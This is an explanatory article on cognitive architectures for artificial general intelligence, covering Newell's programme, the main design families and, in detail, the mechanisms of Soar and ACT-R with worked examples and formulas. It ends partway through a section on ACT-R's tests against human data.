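# Cognitive architectures for artificial general intelligence: their main designs and how much of the human mind they cover

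## What a cognitive architecture is

A cognitive architecture is a proposal for the parts of a mind that stay the same regardless of what the mind knows. It specifies which memory systems a mind has, what form their contents take, and which processes use and change those contents. Researchers usually implement the proposal as a program that has to carry out tasks. Some hope to use cognitive architectures to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the breadth of human abilities.

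### Fixed structure and changeable content

Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare a cognitive architecture to a building. The foundation, roof and rooms are permanent, while the owner can move or replace the furniture and appliances. A mind's memories and processes are like the rooms, and its beliefs, goals and knowledge are like the furniture. Learning French or forgetting a telephone number therefore changes what a person knows but not the architecture. Allen Newell (1927–1992), the American researcher in AI and psychology who set the field's programme, preferred to compare the architecture to computer hardware and the contents of memory to software, as Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) report in *In Pursuit of Mind*.

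Designers must decide which functions to build into the architecture and which to leave to the knowledge it holds, and Langley and colleagues point out that architectures differ in this. For many years Soar, one of the oldest designs, kept all its long-term knowledge as rules for action. Its developers later added separate memories for facts and for past experiences, so the architecture itself now provides functions that had been left to the rules. Such choices affect what a system can learn for itself and what its designers can tune in advance.

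They also make it harder to say what an architecture can do, because an architecture does nothing until someone puts knowledge into it. Paul Rosenbloom, who built Soar with Newell and John Laird, writes this as "system = architecture + variations". In *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) uses "variations" to mean whatever is added to the fixed architecture in a given case. For example, Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors. Soar itself has none, so Rosie's ability to see should not be counted as a capability of Soar.

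According to *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017), a cognitive architecture makes strong assumptions about how thinking works, its modules usually share the same memories, and it comes with a programming language that reflects those assumptions. Ordinary software engineering uses the word "architecture" more loosely, for any plan for dividing a program into modules.

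### Newell's call for unified theories

The programme began in the early 1970s, when Newell commented on the papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists. He admired the papers but doubted that they would ever form a coherent whole. Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had found and 24 either-or questions with which they tried to explain them, such as nature or nurture, and serial or parallel processing. He observed that the questions never got settled. One of his examples was the finding that people who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report the items in pairs. A journal had just published a new explanation of this, eighteen years and some hundreds of papers after the first, and Newell was confident that it would not settle the question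 either.

Newell's explanation was that people can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on their goals, their background knowledge and small details of the set-up. A theory that describes someone's memory but not how that person decides what to do next can fit almost any result, because the theorist can assume a new method for each experiment. Newell wanted theories to include this missing part, which he called the control structure. He suggested three ways to achieve this: build complete models of single tasks, coordinate research on one large task such as chess, or write a single program that would take the instructions for many different experiments and carry them all out. The third became the model for cognitive architectures.

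In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell again argued for a single theory of the mind: "It is one mind that minds them all." His main example was Soar, which he applied to typing, learning skills by practice, logic puzzles, checking sentences against facts, and the stages by which children come to understand a balance beam. Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, conceded that these treatments varied in depth and adequacy, and offered Soar as one of several candidates that the field would need. Laird and Rosenbloom acknowledge that Soar in those years had little ability to interact with an environment, and that most of its models of human thought were unfinished.

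Herbert Simon, Newell's closest collaborator, did not accept the call. He went on writing programs that simulated people over a fair range of tasks without claiming to model the whole mind. A 1995 critique, *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, argues that Newell had no adequate answer to the difficulties that beset psychology's grand theories of the 1930s, or to the problem of irrelevant specification. This problem arises because a programmer must settle many details before a program will run, and the theory may not specify most of them. When the program then matches human data, it is hard to tell which details are responsible.

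That objection is strongest against an architecture meant as a theory of human thought. An engineer who wants a working robot can accept details that match nothing in human psychology. The field has aimed from the start both to explain human thought and to build capable agents, and these aims call for different tests. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, note that a system meant to think like a person should make the errors that people make, whereas one meant to think rationally should reach consistent and correct conclusions. A model that gets sums wrong as often as schoolchildren do succeeds as psychology but is unreliable for arithmetic. Users of ACT-R, the other long-established design, mostly report how closely their models fit human reaction times and error rates. Soar's users have put more weight on what their agents can do, as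 with TacAir-Soar, which played the part of fighter pilots in simulated air combat for military training. Langley and colleagues nevertheless think the two aims help each other, and the field's history supports them.

### Memories, rules and the cycle

Most of the classic designs share a few parts. *Working memory* is a small, fast-changing store that holds the system's current goals, what it perceives, and what it has just concluded. The long-term memories change slowly, through learning. *Procedural memory* holds knowledge of how to act. *Declarative memory* holds facts, and is called *semantic memory* when it holds only general facts. *Episodic memory*, which not all designs have, holds the system's own past experiences.

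Procedural memory often consists of *production rules*, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The idea came from Newell and Simon's recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. Newell and Simon charted every decision on paper and could write the conditions that held when the person made it next to each one. Newell later told Laird that once he had collected these pairs of conditions and actions, he had a program.

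The system runs its rules in a repeating cycle. It matches their conditions against working memory, chooses among the rules that fit, and carries out the chosen action, which changes working memory or the outside world. The order of the steps depends on the results of each action, rather than being written in advance as it is in an ordinary program.

Take a guest who wants to make tea in a strange kitchen. Working memory holds the goal and what the guest can see: an empty kettle, a tap and three closed cupboards. Among the guest's many rules are these:

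- If the goal is a hot drink, and there is an empty kettle and a tap, fill the kettle at the tap.
- If a kettle is full and switched off, switch it on.
- If the goal needs something that is out of sight, and there is a closed cupboard, open the cupboard.

The rules aren't tied to a particular kettle or cupboard, so they work in a kitchen the guest has never seen. Langley explains that items in working memory are typically specific, that long-term knowledge is often general, and that matching connects the two, so a rule about "a kettle" can apply to the specific kettle in this kitchen.

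In the first cycle, the filling rule fits once and the cupboard rule fits three times, once for each cupboard. The system has to choose among these four matches. Depending on the design, it does so by the order of the rules, by a score for how useful each rule has been, or by further knowledge about which action to prefer. Suppose it fills the kettle first, because boiling takes longest. Working memory now records that the kettle is full.

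In the second cycle the kettle is not empty, so the filling rule no longer fits. The switching-on rule does fit, and the architecture selects it for the same reason.

That leaves the cupboards, and nothing in view favours any of them. The guest's other memories may supply a general fact, that people tend to keep tea near the kettle, or an episode, such as finding the tea above the kettle in a friend's flat last week. The retrieved fact or episode goes into working memory, where another rule can match it and pick the cupboard nearest the kettle. The architecture consists of the memories and the cycle, not the knowledge about tea, and it would work just as well for changing a tyre.

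The steps in this example are larger than those in a serious model. According to Langley, the basic operations in most of these designs correspond to about 50 to 100 milliseconds of human thought, so such a model would need dozens of cycles to get the kettle to the tap. Many designs are also based on the assumption that a mind can search its long-term memory in parallel, or nearly so, but can carry out only one or a few operations at a time.

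Small mistakes in the rules can have large effects. Laird and Rosenbloom reprint a 1973 demonstration by Newell, with four rules and room for five items in working memory. When several rules fit, the program applies the first one in the list. Over three cycles it adds some items and marks another as old, which allows a rule that prints the word HI to run. Printing changes nothing in working memory, so the same rule fits again and the program prints HI over and over.

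Another, deeper weakness is that a traditional rule applies only when all its conditions match, and often only some of them do. Langley gives the example of a man who wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. Readers immediately recognize the blackmail by filling in what the story leaves out. Langley expects systems that require complete matches to have trouble with this, and suggests reasoning by analogy as one remedy.

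### Symbolic, distributed and hybrid designs

The kitchen example treated knowledge as a set of separate statements, such as "the kettle is empty". Designs that work this way are *symbolic*. In a *distributed* design, knowledge lies in patterns over many simple units, as in a neural network, and no single unit need stand for the kettle. *Hybrid* designs use both. (Kotseruba and Tsotsos use the term "emergent" for the distributed group.)

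Kotseruba and Tsotsos find that symbolic systems are good at planning and reasoning but less able to cope with perception and a changing environment, and that their initial knowledge takes a lot of human work to set up. Distributed systems learn and adapt more easily, but their knowledge is hard to inspect, logical inference is awkward, and new learning can damage what they learned before.

Most architectures now combine symbolic and emergent approaches. Of the 84 architectures in the survey, 48 are hybrid, 22 symbolic and 14 emergent. Ten of the hybrids are essentially symbolic systems with a separate module, such as a neural network, for processing sensory input. The other 38 mix the two approaches more thoroughly.

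Only 34 of the 84 architectures were given one of these labels by their own makers, and earlier surveys disagreed about how to label even Soar and ACT-R. To be consistent, Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted everything except explicit symbols and their manipulation as sub-symbolic, including plain numbers. A rule-based system therefore counts as a hybrid if it uses a score to choose between rules. This puts Soar, which its makers do not call a hybrid, in the same group as Clarion, which keeps a whole class of its knowledge in neural networks. The count shows that purely symbolic designs have become a minority, but it is much weaker evidence of how many designs give neural networks a central role.

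### The size of the field and its six main designs

The same survey gives the best-known estimate of the field's size, though it is now dated. Around 2016, Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that there were roughly 300 cognitive architectures, at least a third of them active. They found 195 by name in surveys, online catalogues and Google Scholar. They kept the 84 that existed as software, had at least one practical application and had several peer-reviewed publications, though they were somewhat more lenient with the newest projects. Of those 84, 49 were still in development. Only a few openly aimed at artificial general intelligence, among them Soar, ACT-R and CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog. The survey left out deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because at that time it was not a unified framework.

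The makers of the six architectures described in full below disagree about what a mind needs most. Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom, who built Soar, think it is the ability to search for a way forward whenever knowledge runs out and to remember the result as a new rule. John Anderson's ACT-R rests on the view that a mind needs a memory in which items become easier or harder to retrieve depending on how they have been used. Ron Sun designed Clarion around explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, and implicit knowledge, which they cannot, each with its own way of learning. Kenneth Forbus's Companion relies mainly on analogy, making sense of a new situation by matching it to one it already knows. John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, who built LISA, also start from analogy, but they think the main requirement is a way for a neural network to keep track of who does what to whom. Hummel and Heaton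 (2026), in *From basic affordances to symbolic thought*, are still asking what lets human brains reason with symbols when most other animals cannot. Ben Goertzel, the leading figure behind OpenCog, holds that a general intelligence needs several methods of reasoning working on one shared store of knowledge, so that each can help when another gets stuck.

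## Soar and problem solving by search

Soar treats every task as a search from a current state to a desired one. It searches by applying *operators*, actions that turn one state into another. The states and operators make up a *problem space*. In the eight puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, the states are the arrangements of the tiles, and the operators slide a neighbouring tile into the gap. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *Soar*, extended this description from puzzles to all goal-directed thought.

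Soar treats even routine activities such as tying a shoe as searches, although nobody experiences them that way. In these searches, the system already has the knowledge to choose the right operator at every step. If some of that knowledge is missing, the same system has to explore. One design can therefore cover both the expert and the beginner.

The case for Soar rests on its use of a few general mechanisms. Designers cannot foresee every difficulty a general intelligence will meet, so they cannot build a module for each. When Soar cannot settle a decision, such as which operator to choose or how to carry it out, it makes that decision a new task with its own problem space. Soar needs no planning module, because planning is a search for which operator to apply next. A single learning mechanism that stores the results of these searches can then improve every kind of decision.

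Laird and colleagues supported this with the *weak methods*, the general search techniques that people use when they know little about a task. Programmers normally write each method as a separate procedure. In hill climbing, for example, the searcher always takes the step that most improves the situation. Soar did this once it had a way to score states and a rule to prefer operators that led to higher scores. With the added knowledge that an opponent makes every other move, it searched as a chess program does.

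A larger test was R1-Soar, which did about a sixth of the work of R1, an industrial program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. One small order took 1,731 decisions when Soar had no special rules to guide its choice of operators. Two such rules cut this to 243, and eight more cut it to 150. Surprisingly little extra knowledge turned a slow general problem solver into something close to a specialist. However, people had designed the problem spaces, and a good choice of states and operators already makes a problem easier to solve.

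### The decision cycle

In the tea-making example, the system chose which rule to carry out. Soar chooses among operators instead, and its rules are smaller pieces of knowledge about those operators. Separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it and apply it, so a programmer can add a new reason for or against an action without rewriting the existing ones.

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides the cycle into five phases:

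1. **Input.** Soar adds new information from perception, and anything it has retrieved from long-term memory, to working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** All the matching rules fire in parallel. Some draw simple conclusions, for instance that an object less than eight inches away is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators or express preferences among them. This goes on until no more rules fire.
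3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. **Application.** Rules that match the selected operator fire and change working memory, which may include creating a command for the motor system.
5. **Output.** Soar sends the commands to the motor system and other modules.

A preference can mark an operator as acceptable, as one to reject, as better than another, or as the best or worst available. It can also indicate that the choice between two operators does not matter. The selection procedure combines these preferences and contains no knowledge of the task.

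Proposals and simple conclusions last only as long as the conditions that produced them. If a robot's rules propose moving forward and something then blocks its path, the proposal disappears. Changes made in the application phase stay, because an agent counting objects, for example, must keep its count when it looks away.

### Impasses and substates

An *impasse* arises when Soar's knowledge does not settle what to do next. Laird describes three types:

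- **State no-change.** No rule proposes an operator. Soar usually has to find a new operator for the situation.
- **Operator tie or conflict.** There are several proposals, and the preferences either fail to single one out or contradict each other. (Counting ties and conflicts separately gives four types.)
- **Operator no-change.** Soar has selected an operator, but it remains selected from one cycle to the next. Usually no rule says how to carry it out. Sometimes the action just takes time in the outside world, and the agent waits.

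In each case Soar creates a *substate*, a separate workspace inside working memory with its own operators and preferences, and runs the same decision cycle there. Processing in the substate must propose an operator after a state no-change, compare the candidates after a tie, or work out the action from smaller steps after an operator no-change. A robot that has selected *fetch* but has no rule for fetching can select *find-object*, *go-to-object* and *pick-up-object* in the substate. If one of these is also too complex to apply directly, Soar creates another substate below the first.

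Rules in a substate can read everything in the state above. Their changes stay local unless they add something to the higher state, and such an addition is called a *result*. When the impasse ends, Soar deletes the rest of the substate.

Deliberation is slow, and the world may change in the meantime. Laird describes an agent working out which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. The proposals for the missing blocks disappear and a single operator remains, so Soar selects it and abandons the deliberation. An agent can also track the time and settle for a poor or even random choice.

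### From a tie to a learned rule

Suppose blocks A, B and C are side by side on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it. One rule proposes moving any clear block to its place in the tower if the block it goes on is also clear. This rule fires twice, proposing *move B onto C* and *move A onto B*. No rule ranks one move above the other, so they tie.

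1. Soar creates a substate for making the choice. Rules there propose evaluating each of the two moves. They also mark the two evaluations as equally good, so that the choice of which to do first does not cause another tie. Suppose Soar starts with *move B onto C*.
2. No rule can score this move directly. The evaluation therefore leads to an operator no-change impasse and a second substate, where Soar copies the positions of the blocks and makes the move in the copy.
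3. In the copy, B is now on C, and the only proposal left is *move A onto B*. Soar selects it, and the imagined tower matches the goal.
4. Soar records the success and adds a preference to the original state: *move B onto C* is best. This resolves the tie. Both substates disappear, and Soar moves the real block.

The new preference is a result, and Soar learns a rule as soon as a result appears. It works backwards through the rules that produced the preference. If a rule tested something that existed only inside a substate, Soar looks for what produced it. If a rule tested something in the original state, that becomes a condition of the new rule. Soar then replaces the particular blocks with variables, which leaves roughly this:

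*If the goal is to have one block on a second and the second on a third, and all three are clear, and there is a proposal to move the second onto the third, then that move is best.*

Soar did not use the blocks' colours in its reasoning, so they do not appear in the rule. When Soar next has to build such a tower from three other blocks, the same two kinds of proposal appear. The learned rule fires during the elaboration phase and marks one of them as best, so there is no tie and Soar makes its selection without looking ahead.

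What Soar learns depends on the path its search takes. If it had evaluated *move A onto B* first, A would have covered B in the copy while B still had to go onto C. Soar could then have ended the tie by rejecting that move, and it could have learned a rule against covering a block that still has to move.

### What rule learning gains and costs

Laird and colleagues found that Soar examined 20 states when it solved one eight-puzzle problem without learning. With learning switched on, it examined 15, because rules it learned during the early moves helped with the later ones. When it solved the same problem again, it examined 10. Practice on a different eight-puzzle problem reduced the number from 20 to 16, so some of the learning carried over.

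The gains for R1-Soar look much larger. The order that had taken 1,731 decisions took 485 with learning switched on, and 7 when Soar repeated it with the 59 rules it had learned. Much of the gain on the repeat came from remembering the answer, since the order was identical.

A more informative test used 15 typical orders and a later version of R1-Soar, which covered about a quarter of R1's work and already had many rules to guide it. The number of decisions fell by 14% on average during the first round with learning. When the system repeated the orders, it needed 49% fewer decisions than at the start, and after a second round of learning it needed 84% fewer. Laird and colleagues attribute the second round's contribution entirely to stored results for orders that the system had already seen. Learning on one order had only a small effect on the others, and it was sometimes harmful. Some learned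 rules were too general and sent the search down the wrong path, and recovering took time.

The blocks example shows how a rule can become too general. If the look-ahead had counted as a success once A was on B and B was on C, without checking whether the goal required anything more, the learned rule would omit that check too. When the goal is a four-block tower, with D on A, A on B and B on C, the rule would then match twice. It would mark *move B onto C* as best, but also *move A onto B*, which is a mistake because B still has to move.

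Preferences are a less obvious source of error. Programmers sometimes put part of the test for a correct answer into the preferences, but the learning mechanism used to ignore preferences when it worked backwards, so the learned rule lacked a necessary condition. Soar's designers had assumed that preferences made a search faster without affecting whether its answer was correct. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, the current mechanism also traces the preferences that mattered to the choice. This makes the learned rules narrower but more reliable.

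The rules Soar learns can also be too specific. Under version 9.4, an arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules, including one that applied only when it was subtracting 7 from 0 and borrowing across another 0 from a 5. Under version 9.6, the same agent learned eight rules, and the corresponding rule also covers borrowing across a zero with other digits. This is because version 9.6 records the variables and limits in the original rules as well as the values that matched, which were all that version 9.4 recorded.

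Learned rules can also slow Soar down, because it has to match them against working memory repeatedly. In the 1980s, a rule that copied the unchanged parts of a state could match once for every possible ordering of the objects in it. Laird and colleagues had Soar split the copying into small rules that each deal with one object. Soar also reorders the conditions of new rules so that fewer partial matches build up. Laird reports that learning in the current version adds very little overhead and saves much more time than it takes.

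Rule learning is off by default in Soar. Even when it is on, Soar does not compile decisions that depend on numeric preferences into rules, because these decisions involve chance and the same reasoning might come out differently the next time.

### Learning from reward, and three added systems

Soar originally stored all its long-term knowledge as rules. Laird and colleagues included this approach in a list of eleven hypotheses in 1987, along with the hypothesis that a single way of learning would be enough. Later versions of Soar abandoned both hypotheses.

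*Reinforcement learning* adjusts choices in the light of reward. Some rules attach a number to an operator as an estimate of the reward that will follow from selecting it. Call this estimate Q, the reward that follows r, and the estimate for the next operator Q′. In one standard method that Soar uses, called SARSA, the new estimate is

Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

where α sets how large the correction is and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If Q is 2, Q′ is 5, r is 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the estimate rises to 2.25. The operator gains value because it led to a promising situation, even though it brought no immediate reward. Soar consults these numbers only when its other preferences leave the choice open. A programmer can therefore give a robot firm rules against collisions and let it learn from reward how fast to approach an object.

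An agent retrieves facts from *semantic memory* with a cue, a partial description such as "a room with a trash can in it". Any feature of a stored item can serve as a cue, whereas a rule works only from its conditions to its actions. Storing facts separately also keeps working memory small, which matters because matching slows down as working memory grows. When several items fit the cue, Soar favours those that the agent has used recently or often, or that are linked to what is now in working memory, a method taken from ACT-R. Soar does not learn facts automatically, so the agent has to store them deliberately.

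One test of this memory used a puzzle in which people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and look for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). A Soar model solved such puzzles by repeatedly retrieving from memory. Its results accounted for 98% of the variation in how difficult people found the puzzles.

*Episodic memory* automatically stores a snapshot of the top state in working memory at the end of each decision. The top state is the agent's main situation, without any substates. The agent can later describe part of a situation, retrieve the best match, and step forwards or backwards from there. A robot can use this to recall where it last saw someone. To save space, Soar stores only what has changed since the previous snapshot, but retrieving old episodes still gets slower as they accumulate. The snapshots contain no generalizations, so the agent has to derive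 them itself, for example by comparing past episodes to learn what an action does.

The *spatial-visual system* holds shapes and positions, which are awkward to handle as symbols. It can extract statements such as "this object is to the left of that one" and pass them to working memory. An agent can also use it to imagine things, for instance moving a vehicle along a planned path to see whether it would hit anything.

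Laird illustrates how these systems work together by asking the reader to picture the word WOW, turn it upside down, and say when they last saw that person's sister. In Soar, the spatial-visual system rotates the word and recognizes MOM. Semantic memory supplies the word's meaning and the fact that a mother's sister is an aunt, and episodic memory supplies the last meeting with her. Rules start each of these steps, so the new systems still depend on the original decision cycle.

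Soar's *appraisal module* exists only in an experimental version. In appraisal theory, emotions result from judging how a situation bears on one's goals. Robert Marinier, Laird and Richard Lewis used such judgments as an internal source of reward, so that an agent could learn before it reached its goal. Laird rates Soar's handling of emotion as only partial and says it needs more work.

### Simulated pilots and learning from instruction

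The largest Soar system is still TacAir-Soar, which simulates pilots for military training. Laird and others began it in 1992, and it has more than 8,000 rules. Together with its helicopter counterpart, RWA-Soar, it could fly every type of tactical air mission that the United States flew at the time. The simulated pilots changed missions and chains of command in flight and communicated in standard military language. This is good evidence that Soar can use a large body of knowledge quickly enough for a changing situation, but because people wrote the rules, it isn't evidence about learning.

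Later work tried to replace some of that programming with teaching. In *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, Huffman and Laird (1995) taught a Soar agent new procedures through instructions in English. In Soar, all such knowledge has to be about operators: when to propose one, when to prefer it, what it does and when it ends. If the agent reasons in a substate about what an instruction means, Soar can compile the outcome into a rule. Rule learning only summarizes reasoning, but that reasoning can include guesses that go beyond the evidence, so an agent can learn things that did not follow from what it already knew.

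The robot agent Rosie has taken this furthest. Since 2011 it has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing problems. For each game, the teacher explains the goal, the legal moves, the ways to fail and any special terms, such as "captured". Rosie generalizes from a single explanation. It has also learned delivery and patrol tasks.

Rosie starts with much built-in knowledge, however, and understands only restricted English. It makes little progress without close guidance from a teacher, and it cannot form new abstract concepts on its own. Laird considers this the most important gap in Soar: it cannot develop broad ability from its architecture and some innate knowledge. He also warns that a few successful agents do not prove that a capability will extend to every task. After 40 years of work on Soar, he still senses that essential elements are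 missing. That counts against the original claim that a few general mechanisms, given enough knowledge, would be sufficient.

### Soar and language models

Language models are a new source of the knowledge that human teachers and programmers have had to supply to Soar. In 2022, James Kirk and colleagues in the Soar project published a paper on prompting language models to help agents learn tasks with less supervision. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

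*CogRec* (2025) describes a system that combines Soar with a language model to recommend items to users. Working memory holds facts such as a user's liking for science fiction. When Soar's own knowledge does not settle what to do, it reaches an impasse and the system consults the language model. Rule learning is meant to make these requests less frequent, and people can inspect the learned rules, which helps to explain a recommendation. However, if the language model gives a wrong answer, Soar may compile the error into a lasting rule.

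Other researchers have asked whether *language agents* already do what Soar does. These are language models run inside software that gives them memory, tools and a control loop. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for such agents and 42 more specialized systems. Many of the newer systems can recover from failures or build reusable skills, but none combined all three parts of Soar's method: recognizing the type of impasse, working on it in a separate substate, and compiling the solution so that the impasse does not recur. Fan and Lan propose testing this combination in language agents, but do not assume it would improve their performance.

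## ACT-R and the fitting of memory to human data

An ACT-R model has to match human response times and errors as well as do the task. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, also want it to predict which brain areas will be active. Many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and nobody can look inside the mind to see which is right. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, describe how Anderson narrowed the choice by assuming that the mind's mechanisms are the ones that would work best. This assumption is the "rational" in ACT-R's full name, Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational. If it is correct, the speed and errors of human memory give designers good evidence of what memory is for, which is why the models are tested against them.

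### Forgetting as a response to the environment

Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, argue that forgetting can be useful, because any system with a huge store has to make some items harder to reach than others, and the best policy is to keep ready whatever it is most likely to need. They could not record every demand on people's memories, so they used three substitutes: the words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, the words that adults said to children, and the senders of Anderson's e-mail over nearly five years. For each record, they measured how well an item's use over 100 days predicted its use on the next day (for the speech, they used 100 utterances and the next utterance).

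A word's past frequency was a very good predictor of whether it would appear again. A word that had appeared in the headlines on half of the previous 100 days had about an even chance of appearing on the next. In all three records, the odds of a new appearance also fell as a *power function* of the time since the last one. With the headlines' exponent of 0.73, each doubling of the gap cut the odds by about 40%. The odds therefore fall by a smaller fraction with each passing day, unlike radioactive decay, which removes a fixed fraction in every unit of time. Human forgetting has the same shape. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of how much effort a learner saves when relearning nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days, and a power function fits them closely.

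The exponents differ, though, lying between 0.73 and 0.83 in the three records, while Ebbinghaus's is 0.126. Anderson and Schooler had predicted only that the form would be the same, because converting the likelihood that an item will be needed into a memory test score can change the exponent. They believe memory has this form because the environment does, but allow that the match could be accidental.

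### Modules, buffers and one rule at a time

Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, divide the mind into modules that work at the same time. The visual system locates and identifies objects, and a manual module moves the hands. The declarative module searches long-term memory. A goal module keeps track of what the person is trying to do, and an imaginal module holds the current state of a problem, such as a half-solved equation.

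Production rules coordinate the modules, but they can test only the contents of the modules' *buffers*. Each buffer holds a single *chunk*, such as the fact that 8 + 4 = 12 or an object on a screen. Together, the buffers are ACT-R's working memory. In each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds, one rule that matches the buffers fires and changes their contents or sends requests to the modules.

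An ACT-R model of someone typing the sum of 8 and 4 might use two rules. The first requests a fact about 8 and 4, and the declarative module searches many memories in parallel. When the right chunk arrives in the buffer, the second rule triggers the manual module to type 12. The two rules take 100 milliseconds in the model, and the retrieval and finger movements add to that. The model therefore predicts when each step happens, and researchers can check its predictions against people's reaction times.

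ACT-R's small buffers reflect a claim that people are aware only of the object they are attending to and the fact they have just remembered, but they are inconvenient for engineers. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that ACT-R models must rely heavily on declarative memory for intermediate results, and that developers of real-world applications add task-specific buffers. An agent that processes language, for instance, may have special buffers for partial results. These additions make the system more capable but weaken the claim about human limits.

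### The formulas for memory

Every chunk in declarative memory has an *activation*, a number that says how readily it can be used now. One part of it reflects the chunk's history. This is the *base-level activation*, B:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here n is the number of times the chunk has been used, t₁ to tₙ are the seconds since each use, d is the decay rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each use adds an amount that shrinks as a power function of time. Most models set d to 0.5.

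The other part, *spreading activation*, comes from the context. The total activation, A, is

A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …

with one term for each item in the current goal. W is the share of attention that an item gets, so with three items each W is 1/3. S₁, S₂ and so on are the strengths of the links from these items to the chunk. Each strength equals S − ln(fan), where S is a constant, usually 1.5 to 2, and the *fan* is the number of facts linked to that item. An item with many links gives less help to each of its facts.

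Activation also varies at random from moment to moment, and a retrieval succeeds only if the activation is above a threshold, τ. The probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − A)/s))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and s is the amount of noise, typically 0.4. A chunk whose activation is exactly at the threshold has an even chance of retrieval. The time a successful retrieval takes, in seconds, is

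T = F × exp(−A)

where F is a scaling factor. Both F and τ have varied a good deal between models, but the two tend to move together: F is roughly 0.35 × exp(τ). A chunk at the threshold therefore takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve.

For example, someone may have used a new colleague's name 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. With d at 0.5, these uses contribute 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032. The total is 0.448, and its natural logarithm is about −0.80. The latest use supplies 70% of the total. If the context gives no help, A is also −0.80. If the threshold is −1, F is 0.35 × exp(−1), or 0.129, and the retrieval time is 0.129 × exp(0.80), or about 0.29 seconds. The chance of retrieving the name is 62%.

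The person now uses the name a fourth time. One second later, this use contributes 1, more than twice as much as the three earlier uses combined. Activation rises to 0.36, retrieval takes 0.09 seconds, and the chance of success is 97%. If the name does not come up again for 100 seconds, activation falls to −1.22 and the chance of success to 37%, compared with 17% without the fourth use.

The base-level formula fails to reproduce the well-known finding that, after a long delay, people remember better if they spread out their earlier study. Anderson and Schooler found a similar pattern in their three records. With a single decay rate, moving the first of two study sessions further into the past can only lower the activation. Anderson and Schooler had dealt with this by letting the decay of each use depend on the gap since the previous one, but the standard 2004 formula has a fixed decay rate,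 d. According to *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider, no single text defines ACT-R completely, and important details, including this decay rate, change from source to source without explanation.

### How ACT-R chooses and learns rules

When several rules match the buffers, ACT-R compares their *utilities*, numbers that reflect how useful each rule has been. It adds random noise and fires the rule with the highest result. The probability that rule 1 wins is

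exp(U₁/k) / (exp(U₁/k) + exp(U₂/k) + …)

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the utilities of the matching rules, and k sets the amount of noise. In the 2004 version, a rule's utility was the estimated chance that it would lead to the goal, multiplied by the value of the goal, minus the expected cost in time. The current version learns utilities directly from rewards. When a reward arrives, every recently used rule gets a new utility, which *Introduction to ACT R* gives as

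U + α(R − Δ − U)

where U is the old utility, R is the reward, Δ is the number of seconds between the choice of the rule and the reward, and α is the learning rate. The default for α is 0.2, according to *Utility Learning* (2020). A reward of 10 raises the utility of a rule that fired two seconds earlier from 0 to 1.6, but that of a rule that fired eight seconds earlier only to 0.4.

The noise lets ACT-R reproduce a human inefficiency. In a 1964 experiment, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one button lit up 90% of the time. The best policy is always to choose that button, but in many such tasks people choose each option about as often as it succeeds. Anderson and colleagues modelled the participants' gradual learning with two competing rules and one estimated parameter. With enough practice, their model would choose the better button 86% of the time, and so be right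 on about 79% of trials instead of 90%. This fits poorly with the assumption that mental mechanisms are the best available, unless some randomness makes up for the lost accuracy by helping people notice when the odds change.

ACT-R also makes new rules by merging two that fire in succession. Suppose a person has learned to answer "vanilla" with 7. At first, one rule retrieves the number that goes with the word and a second rule types it. The merged rule types 7 as soon as "vanilla" appears, with no retrieval. The new rule is never selected at first, but its utility grows each time ACT-R creates it again, so skill develops gradually with practice. In Soar, a learned rule is available at once. ACT-R cannot merge two rules if the first directs the eyes to a word and the second depends on reading it, because the merged rule would have to assume the word without reading it.

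### Three tests against human data

The best support for the memory formulas comes from experiments on the *fan effect*, in which the more facts people know about something, the longer they take to recognize any one of them. Pirolli and Anderson had participants practise recognizing the same sentences, such as "A hippie was in the park", for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. If the three main words each get a third of the attention, increasing the number of sentences containing "hippie" from one to three lowers the activation of the sentence by ln(3)/3, or 0.37, which makes retrieval 44% slower.

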